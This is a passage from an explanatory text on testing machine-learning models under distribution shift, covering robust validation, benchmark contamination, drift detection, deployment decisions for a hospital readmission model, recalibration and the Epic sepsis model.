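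Thams and colleagues warn that restricting the set can also make the worst-case loss too optimistic, if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. For example, the 0.58 nats for the readmission model does not account for nursing homes. A hospital could report both rows of the earlier table, which would at least show how much of the reassurance comes from the assumption about age.

### Estimating how large a shift to expect

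Testing a model against distribution shift requires choosing the size of the shift as well as its kind. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, estimate the size from variation within the validation data. They see no reason to expect future data to differ from today's by less than parts of today's data already differ from the rest.

They use conformal prediction, but with sets of possible outcomes instead of intervals. Each set contains every outcome whose score, a measure of how badly it fits the model's prediction, is below a threshold. To choose a threshold for 95% coverage, they

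1. draw many random directions in the space of inputs, each a weighted combination such as a mixture of age and blood pressure;
2. look along each direction for the slab of cases, containing at least a third of the data for example, where the sets most often miss the truth;
3. raise the threshold until even that slab has 95% coverage, for at least 95% of the directions.

A faster version uses half the data to find the direction in which scores rise most steeply and the other half to set the threshold.

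The higher threshold gives more than 95% coverage on the validation data as a whole, and the surplus determines the radius, meaning the largest shift the sets can absorb. If overall coverage is $\beta$, the radius in Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\rho=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{\beta}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose a model that predicts length of stay needs wider intervals to cover 95% of patients in its worst slab, and the wider intervals cover 97.7% of all patients. The radius is then about 0.012 nats, which is also the size of the smallest shift that could raise the readmission model's error to 15%.

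The sets then have at least 95% coverage on any target within that radius, apart from a small correction that shrinks as the validation sample grows. This holds whether the inputs, their relation to the outcome or both have changed. Beyond the radius, coverage declines gradually. In the example, it would still be about 93% or more after a shift of 0.03 nats. The guarantee is an average over the target's cases, so coverage could be much lower in a small subgroup.

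The protection also depends on the radius being large enough, which we cannot confirm from the validation data. The slabs differ only in their inputs, so a future change in the relation between inputs and outcomes could easily exceed any shift estimated from them. Choosing a very large radius to be safe is impractical, because protecting against every shift of 0.22 nats would require 99.98% coverage on the validation data, and intervals that wide would often be useless.

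Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on new versions of image collections, which other researchers had built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Standard prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage with every method of estimating the radius that the team tried, and were not substantially larger. But these were mild shifts between collections designed to be alike. Cauchois and colleagues describe their way of choosing the radius as heuristic and say that the right level of robustness remains an open question.

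### Cases that are not in the data

Reweighting can only make existing cases count for more or less, so none of the searches above cover targets with kinds of cases that are missing from the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Emergency department records therefore cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care.

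In the earlier example, a tenth of the second hospital's patients are on dialysis, and the model errs on 40% of them. Even with the usual error rates for everyone else, the overall error would be 15.7%. That already exceeds the error limit, although according to the age-mix calculation the model would stay within it until more than 70% of patients were older.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend the search by letting data points move as well as change weight. Moving a case from $\hat x$ to $x$ and changing its weight from 1 to $w$ costs

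$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\theta_2\,\big(\phi(w)\big)_+,$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The measure of stability is the lowest total cost at which the loss reaches the limit. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, no point can move, and the method reduces to the kind of reweighting that Namkoong and colleagues and Gupta and Rothenhäusler use.

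Blanchet and colleagues compared three neural networks that predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000. The network trained on deliberately perturbed inputs was the most stable when the search put only a small penalty on moving data points. When the small penalty was on reweighting them instead, the most stable network was the one trained to give extra weight to cases with high loss. So even the ranking of models can depend on which shifts the search allows.

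A moved point keeps its original outcome, because the method treats points with different outcomes as infinitely far apart. If the search moves a patient's kidney results into the range typical of dialysis, the invented patient still has the readmission outcome of someone with healthier kidneys. The search can reveal that a model's predictions change abruptly just outside its data, but the hospital would need records from real dialysis patients to learn how often the model is wrong about them.

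## What if the training data are unknown?

A hospital that fits its own readmission model can compare new patients with the records it used. It usually can't do this with a large pretrained model, which a company has fitted to an enormous collection of text, images or measurements. Many companies keep these collections secret, so outsiders can't calculate how far a new case is from the training data or be sure that a test set doesn't overlap with it.

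### When the test was in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data include test items or close copies of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A company may collect the test files along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Someone may also include the questions deliberately to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations count too, so removing exact copies isn't enough to eliminate contamination.

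*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an unusually direct check for test questions in a model's training data. The researchers gave four public language models a few solved examples and one question from a test set, then let each model continue writing after its answer. Some produced other questions from the same test set that had not been in the input. An item counted as leaked only if the full question, its options and the reference answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a misspelling. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

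Across 20 test sets, ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models, 85.2, but the lowest, 68.6, when leaked items earned no credit. The second figure is pessimistic because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. On HumanEval, for example, its score fell from 100 to 3.7 because nearly every item had leaked. The check can also miss contamination, since a model may benefit from an item without reproducing it word for word.

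Forecasting has the same problem. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that one benchmark unintentionally included three datasets that other developers had already used to pretrain some of the models under test. Another study tested several models on an electricity dataset that all of them had been pretrained on.

### What counts as outside

ImageNet-C, the collection of damaged photographs, was a reasonable test for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that photographs on the web are often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. They measured how far ImageNet-C and their own test are from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, using a standard distance between the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70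 for their test, which uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures.

The same damaged photograph can therefore be a severe test for one network but resemble the training images of another. If a web-trained network scores well on ImageNet-C, it may be robust, or it may have been trained on similarly damaged images. Li and colleagues also argue that their distortions must be further from the training data because models perform worse on them. This is weaker evidence, because they set the strongest level of distortion so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance.

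Ektefaie and colleagues, who used Spectra splits to separate similar samples within a task's own data, also measured the data's similarity to the pretraining data. The protein model ESM2 was pretrained on UniRef50, a public database of more than 60 million clusters of similar proteins. For each protein in a task, the researchers searched the clusters with matching annotations and counted those whose representative protein was more than 40% similar. ESM2 did better on tasks with more such clusters. Across five tasks, its area under the spectral performance curve ranged from 0.26 for predicting how coronavirus mutations evade antibodies to 0.91 for predicting rifampicin resistance. The rank correlation between this area and the overlap with pretraining data was 0.9. It was also 0.9 for four other protein models tested on five other datasets.

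So a Spectra split with no similar pairs may still contain test proteins that are familiar to ESM2. The evidence for the correlation is suggestive but weak. With five datasets, a rank correlation of 0.9 means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours, and chance would produce a match at least that close about 4% of the time. The P-value given for ESM2, $1.4\times10^{-27}$, cannot come from five independent points. The ESM2 tasks also use different scales, which could account for part of the ordering. Chance performance is an AUC of 0.5 for antibiotic resistance and a rank correlation of 0 for protein brightness.

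### More pretraining, same errors at the extremes

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found a limit to what pretraining can do. They tested 12 models on 10 molecular properties, eight calculated for the same 133,886 small molecules and two for another 10,206. For each property, they estimated how common each value was and held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly very high or very low, as a test set. This set contained a tenth of the molecules for properties in the larger collection and 1,000 molecules for those in the smaller one. They randomly sampled the remaining molecules to make the familiar test set and trained the models on the rest.

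Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the extreme molecules as on the familiar ones. Three of the models were chemical foundation models, which were pretrained on large collections of molecules before being trained on the task. Their errors on familiar molecules were 12%, 31% and 35% lower than those of versions without pretraining, but their errors on extreme molecules hardly differed.

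The results for heat of formation show that a model's score on familiar molecules can be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. EGNN is a small graph network without large-scale pretraining.

| Model | Pretrained | Error, familiar molecules | Error, extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer | Yes | 9.4 | 93.6 |
| ChemBERTa | Yes | 22.9 | 99.7 |
| EGNN | No | 9.4 | 17.8 |

MoLFormer and EGNN did equally well on familiar molecules, but MoLFormer's error on extreme ones was five times EGNN's. The two models differ in their inputs as well as in pretraining. EGNN received the positions of the atoms in space, while MoLFormer worked from a text description. On some other properties, such as the dipole moment, no model did well at the extremes.

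These results are compatible with those for proteins because Ektefaie and colleagues measured overlap in the inputs, whereas Antoniuk and colleagues held out a range of outcomes. Pretraining on unlabelled molecules covers many inputs but supplies no values of the property to be predicted. Models that failed at the extremes often grouped the extreme molecules together correctly but kept their predictions within the range of the training values. Anyone who describes a test as "outside the training data" should therefore specify whether they mean the pretraining data or the task data, and whether the inputs or the outcomes are new.

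### Newer data and private data

Data recorded after training ended cannot have been in the training set. But a lower score on newer data doesn't prove that contamination inflated the older score, because the world may have changed. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) shows this with daily rainfall at American weather stations. It tests Chronos, an earlier generation of one of the two road-traffic forecasters. Newer rainfall was easier to forecast even for a group of gauges that were not in the model's training data, with a loss 10.2 nats lower on records from 2024 onwards than on records from 2010 to 2014.

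They therefore compared gauges over the same years. Chronos's developers had published its training files, so Yang and colleagues could confirm, day by day, that 299 stretches of rainfall were in them. They compared these with 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network, typically about 39 km from the nearest training gauge. The model's loss was about 135 nats, and it was 5 nats higher on the training gauges. After adjusting for how much rain there was to predict, they estimated that being in the training data could have reduced the loss by at most about 5%. That limit assumes the two groups of gauges did not differ in other important ways. Four methods that try to infer from a model's loss whether an item was in its training data did no better than chance.

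Contamination thus barely improved rainfall forecasts, while ERNIE could reproduce whole test sets from memory. A likely reason is that the test sets were repeated more often in the training data. The researchers estimated that each day of rainfall appeared in only about one training excerpt. When they planted exact copies of some records and continued training, the benefit became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in most models, but one model showed none even after 320. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories and discussion forums, so popular test questions may well appear that often. The paper also warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly.

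Private data avoid both the change of period and the copying. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses annual-report questions that their creator kept off the public web until publication. As a further check, it compares models whose training ended at different times. This protection weakens once the questions are public. A hospital's unpublished records stay protected for longer, and they come from the place where the hospital will use the model.

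### Two conditions in one dataset

The road-traffic study compared conditions such as weekdays and weekends within one archive, so it did not need the pretraining data. Any contamination probably affected both conditions about equally. This kind of comparison shows how performance varies between conditions that matter to the user, but not which condition is closer to the training data. If a forecaster does worse at weekends, its pretraining data may have contained few weekends, or weekend traffic may be harder for any model to predict.

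### Close variants of the same question

An evaluator can also change a question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote each task in four versions, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and ran every version six times. Their strictest score is the probability that 16 answers, four to each version, are all correct. If $c_j$ of the six answers to version $j$ were correct, the score for the task is

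$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer among the 24 reduces a task's score from 1 to $5/15$, or a third.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2 percentage points on a single try and by 12 on the strict score. Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers must all be right. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 right only $0.97^{16}=61\%$ of the time. The five models did better than that because errors were concentrated in certain questions. In one task about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

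Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so the 86% does not apply to everyday questions. The drop measures inconsistency, which matters to users whatever its cause. It does not show that models had memorised the wording, because the original questions were new and the best models did about as well on the variants as on the originals. Some errors did suggest that training data had influenced the answers, though. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise.

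Altered versions of long-public questions are better for detecting memorisation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for 89 programming tasks before and after other researchers changed the tasks' requirements or starting code. The success rate fell from 76% to 62% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 84% to 68% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The models may have memorised the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model whose training ended before the originals were public would help to separate these explanations.

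Small changes of this kind produce questions that are still close to a known one, so testing on them gives little evidence of how the model would do on a very different question.

### Distance from cases the user has checked

A user who can't measure a new input's distance from the training data can measure its distance from a reference set of cases on which they have already checked the model. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this with two sizes of the language model Qwen3, which they used to choose among listed options, such as the topic of a news story. They used the model's own embedding to compute each new input's distance to its nearest neighbours in the reference set.

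This distance detected new kinds of task well. In simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 from a new domain, it raised an alarm 97% to 98% of the time. It was almost useless for identifying wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Scores based on the model's uncertainty reached AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.80. Some distant inputs were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the reference cases.

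Distance measures also missed changes in how common each correct label was. When Saeed and colleagues made some news topics much more common than others, the detectors based on confidence or embeddings flagged at most 1% of streams, because each story still looked familiar. A test on the predicted labels detected the change in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases on average. When only half the later cases came from the altered mix, it detected the change in 80% and 86% of streams, respectively.

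The test compares the number of times $O_k$ that the model predicts each label $k$ in the last 50 cases with the number $E_k$ expected from the reference set:

$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}.$$

Suppose a readmission model normally predicts a return for 10 of every 50 patients, and now predicts a return for 20 of 50. The statistic is $10^2/10+10^2/40=12.5$. For a single batch, it would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. A hospital that repeats the test as patients arrive needs a higher threshold, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Saeed and colleagues set theirs by simulation to limit false alarms to 5% of streams, but the observed rates were 6% and 10%.

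The same test also responded to new kinds of task, so an alarm doesn't show what has changed. It also doesn't mean that the model has got worse. Saeed and colleagues conclude that the altered topic frequencies did not reduce accuracy, but their results don't establish this. With the stronger imbalance, the larger model's accuracy after fine-tuning was 87%, compared with 91% on familiar data, but the familiar data included three tasks besides news topics. A fairer comparison would use news stories in their original proportions.

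## How should the results decide whether a model is deployed?

The second hospital has no outcomes of its own, only a forecast that the readmission model will be wrong for 13% of patients if the relation between discharge records and readmission has held, and for 18% if the nursing home has changed it. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what staff will do with the predictions, what they would do without them, and how much harm each kind of error does. The hospital should settle these points before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily set the acceptable error rate just above the model's.

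### What the model has to beat

A statement of intended use should name the patients, the moment of prediction and the action that follows. At the second hospital, the model scores every patient at discharge, and a nurse phones those it flags. The moment of prediction limits which inputs the model can use. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model used before surgery, which cannot rely on anything staff record during the operation.

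The hospital also needs to name the best alternative to the model. Suppose its nurses already use a checklist to decide whom to phone. Of every 1,000 patients the hospital discharges, 150 return within a month. As before, a missed return is as bad as nine needless calls, so the harm is the number of needless calls plus nine times the number of missed returns.

| Policy, per 1,000 patients | Needless calls | Missed returns | Error rate | Harm |
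|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone nobody | 0 | 150 | 15% | 1,350 |
| Phone everybody | 850 | 0 | 85% | 850 |
| Nurses' checklist | 120 | 30 | 15% | 390 |
| Model, relation unchanged | 104 | 26 | 13% | 338 |
| Model, relation changed | 144 | 36 | 18% | 468 |
| Model, same error rate but more missed returns | 78 | 52 | 13% | 546 |

The checklist is wrong about 15% of patients, so 15% is a natural limit for the model's error rate, as long as the model's errors split the same way as the checklist's, with one missed return for every four needless calls. The model does less harm than the checklist at an error rate of 13% and more at 18%. Even at 18%, it does far less harm than phoning everybody or nobody, so a hospital without a checklist would be better off using it, even though its error rate has risen by eight points since training.

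The last row shows the opposite case. The error rate has risen by only three points and is still within the limit, but the model misses twice as many returns as it would with the usual mix of errors and does 40% more harm than the checklist. Phoning nobody has the same 15% error rate as the checklist but does more than three times the harm. The hospital should therefore also set a limit on missed returns in advance, such as 30 per 1,000 patients.

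Riley and colleagues recommend evaluating a model that will guide decisions by its net benefit, which combines both kinds of error in one number. If $TP$ is the number of returns the policy catches, $FP$ the number of needless calls, and $t$ the risk at which a call becomes worth making,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A weight of nine corresponds to $t=10\%$. The checklist's net benefit is then $0.120-0.120/9=0.107$. The model's is 0.112 if the relation has held and 0.098 if it has changed, compared with 0.056 for phoning everybody. Net benefit depends only on which side of the threshold each patient's prediction falls, so a miscalibrated model can still be useful, as Riley and colleagues point out. For example, a patient whose true risk is 60% is still phoned if the model predicts 40%.

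The alternative needs testing in the new setting too, because a shift can worsen its performance more than the model's. This happened to the historical average at one set of new road sensors. The 15% for the checklist should therefore be measured on the second hospital's own patients.

### Reading the results against the limit

With a limit of 15%, the model passes at 13% and fails at 18%. The share of older patients is 50% in both cases and the error among younger patients is 8%, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the error among older patients is 18% or 28%. The model breaks even at an error $e$ where

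$$0.5\times 8\%+0.5\times e=15\%,\qquad e=22\%.$$

The hospital should also read the result at a margin beyond the severity it expects. If a share $s$ of patients are 70 or over, the highest tolerable error among them is

$$e_{\max}(s)=\frac{15\%-8\%\,(1-s)}{s},$$

which is 22% at the expected share of 50%, 19.7% at 60% and 18% at 70%. If the relation holds, the share of older patients can rise by 20 points before the model reaches the limit. If the share stays at 50%, a rise of four points in the error among older patients is enough. The model therefore has plenty of room for an ageing population and very little for a change in what happens to patients after discharge.

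The results can lead to six different decisions.

| What the results show | Decision |
|---|---|
| Performance is within the limits at the expected severity and at the margin | Deploy, and keep checking |
| Performance is within the limits for some kinds of patient only | Restrict the model to those patients |
| The ranking is good, but predicted risks are too high or too low throughout | Recalibrate on local outcomes |
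| The ranking is poor, or the relation has changed | Retrain on local outcomes |
| The verdict depends on something nobody has measured | Collect local outcomes first |
| The alternative is better, and a repair would cost too much | Decline |

The second hospital has to collect outcomes first. It can do this safely by running the model silently, which means recording its predictions without showing them to the nurses, who keep using the checklist. This also prevents the predictions from changing the outcomes used to test the model. If nurses phoned the patients it flagged and the calls prevented the predicted outcome, some correct predictions would look like errors.

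If the error among older patients is 28%, the hospital could still use the model for some patients. Suppose the checklist is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Using the model for younger patients and the checklist for older ones would give an overall error of $0.5\times8\%+0.5\times20\%=14\%$, lower than with either tool alone.

### How many outcomes the hospital needs

Suppose the hospital records whether the model was right about $n$ older patients, and concludes that the relation has changed if the observed error rate is above a cut-off $c$. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 18%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the true rate is 28%. In a normal approximation, these two requirements are

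$$c=0.18+1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times0.82}{n}},\qquad c=0.28-0.842\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{n}}.$$

Setting them equal gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.18\times0.82}+0.842\sqrt{0.28\times0.72}}{0.28-0.18}\right)^2\approx102.$$

The cut-off is about 24%, so the hospital would conclude that the relation has changed if the model was wrong for at least 25 of the 102 patients. Half the hospital's patients are 70 or over, so it needs about 200 consecutive discharges to find 102 in that age group, and then has to wait a month.

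This test has a 5% chance of failing a sound model and a 20% chance of passing a bad one. Reversing those chances may be better for patients, and the hospital can do so by assuming an error rate of 28% until the data show otherwise. By the same calculation, the test then needs 113 patients, 11 more than before, and the model passes if it was wrong about 23 or fewer of them.

Both versions assume that the true rate is either 18% or 28%, but it could be 21% or 23%. To show that it is below the break-even rate of 22%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power, the hospital would need about 630 older patients if the true rate is 18%, and about 2,600 if it is 20%. A sample of about 100 can therefore reveal a failure as large as the one the nursing home might cause, but is too small to show that the model is within the limit. The hospital also needs to check some younger patients, because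 all these figures assume that their error rate has stayed at 8%.

### Restricting use to the area of applicability

A developer who has no outcomes from the target can also limit a model to cases similar to those in its test. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed such a rule, the area of applicability, for environmental maps in 2021. *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*, software documentation by Meyer, Milà and colleagues, describes how to compute it.

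The software can multiply each standardised predictor by its importance in the model, so that differences the model ignores count for little. It then finds the distance $d_k$ from each new place $k$ to the nearest training point and divides it by the average distance $\bar d$ between training points:

$$DI_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d}.$$

To set a threshold for the dissimilarity index, the software calculates the index for every training point, using the distance to the nearest training point outside that point's cross-validation fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers. Any place with a higher index is outside the model's area of applicability, and the map-maker leaves it blank or marks the prediction as unsupported.

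For example, suppose rainfall has an importance of 1 and slope an importance of 0.1, the average distance between training points is 1.2, and the threshold is 0.6. One place differs from its nearest training point by half a standard deviation in rainfall and two standard deviations in slope. Its weighted distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.2^2}=0.54$. Dividing by 1.2 gives an index of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the place is inside the area. Another place differs from its nearest training point by two standard deviations in rainfall and half a standard deviation in slope. Its index is 1.67, so it is outside the area.

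Under this rule, a more severe test allows the model to be used further from its training data. Places inside the area are no further from the training data than the cross-validated points were, so the cross-validation error is a reasonable estimate of the average error there. The choice of folds therefore affects both the estimated error and the area. Holding out whole regions puts the test points further from the training data, which enlarges the area and usually raises the estimated error. Random folds on clustered samples give a low error and a small area. A map-maker who combined the error from random folds with the area from regional folds would be claiming a low error for places further from the training data than the points used to estimate it.

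The area has other weaknesses. A single unusual training point can bring everything near it inside the area, even though one point is little evidence. Meyer and colleagues' software can therefore also count the training points within the threshold distance of each new place. The importance weights come from the training data, so a predictor that never varied there gets no weight, however much it varies in use. If no patient at the training hospital was on dialysis, a dialysis indicator would contribute nothing to the index, and new patients on dialysis would be outside the area only if their values for the other predictors were unusual.

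The area also cannot show whether there is a conditional shift. The second hospital's older patients would be well inside it, even though the model may be wrong about 28% of them.

### Guarantees for the cases a model answers

Another way to restrict a model is to let it answer only when it is confident, and to prove that its error on those answers is below a limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how many labelled cases such a guarantee requires. If the model answers $n$ labelled cases and gets $E$ of them wrong, it earns a certificate for an error limit $\alpha$ when

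$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le E\big)\le\gamma,$$

which means that a model whose error rate was exactly at the limit would do this well with a probability of at most $\gamma$. With a limit of 10% and $\gamma=5\%$, even a model that makes no errors needs 29 cases, because $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$.

The number of answered cases needed for a certificate depends much more on how close the model's true error is to the limit than on how many groups need a certificate. A model with a true error of 5% needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of a certificate. If it needs separate certificates for 50 groups, such as different kinds of patient, it needs 450 cases per group. If its true error is 9% instead of 5%, it needs 13,407 per group. The second hospital has the same problem with its 630 or 2,600 older patients.

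A certificate applies only to the distribution that supplied the labels. Priye and colleagues tested what happens after a shift, using a public collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Some of these requests are out of scope, meaning that they match nothing the assistant can do. The researchers simulated two kinds of shift with five trained classifiers and a target precision of 90%, where precision is the share of answered requests that the model gets right. For one shift they made out-of-scope requests more common, and for the other they kept the requests the same but turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors.

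| Shift | Response | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75% | |
| | Reweight by the true shares | 94% | 46% |
| | Reweight by estimated shares | 87% | 69% |
| Changed relation, severity 5% | Fresh labels | 91% | 52% |
| Changed relation, severity 10% | Fresh labels | | None |

Reweighting corrected for the changed mix of outcomes, but the model then answered fewer than half the requests. The correction also required the true share of each outcome, which a user would rarely know. With estimated shares, the model answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

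Reweighting could not correct for the changed relation between inputs and labels, because when the inputs stay the same, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and every case keeps its old weight. Fresh labels restored the precision at a severity of 5%, but this again meant giving up about half the answers. At 10%, no certificate was possible, probably because the added errors alone used up the whole error allowance.

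Monitoring was too slow to help much. A monitor that checked the labels of 5% of requests detected a changed relation of 2.5% only 11% of the time within 2,000 checks. The shifts were artificial and all in one dataset, so the percentages will differ elsewhere.

### Broken records or different patients

A deployed model's inputs may also change because of errors in the recorded data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall with no change in behaviour, because the software failed to match some users with their listening histories and entered zeros. A real drop in listening may call for retraining the model, while false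 zeros call for repairing the software.

The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of departures it catches. The table shows the average error of three kinds of estimate.

| What changed | Assume nothing changed | Assume different users | Assume faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
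| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each assumption gives a good estimate when it is right, but a worse one than assuming nothing has changed when it is wrong. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on older data with known outcomes. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, they delete ages from the old records until the same share is missing, then fill the gaps as the live system does. They reweight the old records to match the current users, using only fields the fault did not affect. They then run the model on the altered records and score it against the known outcomes.

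In the subscription data with simulated missing values, estimates of the model's accuracy that assumed no change were off by 13.5 percentage points on average. Reweighting alone was off by 4.9 points, and the combined method by 3.0. The combined method was usually the best across four sources of data, but for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, it was off by 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

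The same tests can show which repair is worth making by comparing the model's score with and without each fault. In one simulated week, a failed match affected a large share of users, but fixing it would have improved the score only a little. A changed list of payment types had a much larger effect. In another week, replacing out-of-date listening figures with current ones would have lowered the F1 score.

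These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the user had identified them. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of a 12-week simulation. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and the researchers did not establish why. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and simulating the observed changes in the records did not reproduce it. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a company relying on the method would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

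### Recalibrating or retraining

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital or company has to choose how much of the model to change. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the ranking nearly unchanged, so it takes little work and needs few outcomes. Retraining can also improve the ranking but takes more work. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule for choosing between them on 1.35 million American loans. They fitted a model to predict default using loans issued before 2010, then tracked its performance on nine years of new loans.

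Every year, their rule measures how far the new applicants' data are from those of recent years. If the distance is small, it leaves the model unchanged. If the distance is moderate, it recalibrates the model if the calibration error has passed an alarm level. If the distance is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if calibration or ranking has become poor. The researchers assigned a cost of 1 to a recalibration and 5 to a retraining.

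| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Follow the rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The rule achieved about 60% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining, at about a quarter of the cost. It improved calibration much less, and recalibrating every year worked better for that and cost less. However, performance varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no updates.

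These figures probably overstate how well the rule works. Rahman and Tabassum chose its distance thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, which nobody could have done in 2010. They also assumed that the lender knows every outcome by the end of the year, although many defaults happen later. It is also unclear why the rule's cost is given as 12, since one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 under the researchers' weights. The other 5 may come from fitting the first model.

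A more basic problem is that the rule checks distance first. If the inputs look familiar, it does nothing, even when outcomes show that the model is failing. At the second hospital, it would trigger no action when the error among older patients rose from 18% to 28%. A safer rule would trigger action whenever measured performance passes the limit, and use distance only as an early warning while outcomes are still missing. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can help keep the two apart. It measures how much patient records differ between hospitals or periods, and separately how well a model from one performs in another.

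If only older patients had changed at the second hospital, recalibrating by adding a constant to every patient's log odds would correct the average prediction but make the predictions for younger patients wrong. The hospital would instead need a separate correction for older patients, or a new model if the current one had also become poor at ranking patients within that group.

### A sepsis model that hospitals now train themselves

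Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

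The researchers also compared the model with the care patients were already getting. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, however, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff would have had to respond to the alerts in the other stays as well.

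In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which are a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, rather than all using the same model. Others had criticised the model too, so the Michigan study was probably not the only reason for the changes. Hospitals had been using the original for years before anyone published a large independent test.

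### What current rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical prediction models as medical devices. Its main advice on testing them is in a non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

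According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends that manufacturers validate a device on data from sites that did not supply the training data. It also recommends that they plan subgroup analyses in advance, which may cover age, clinical site and data-collection equipment. MedTech Dive adds that the validation data should sufficiently represent the device's intended patients, and that the FDA recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

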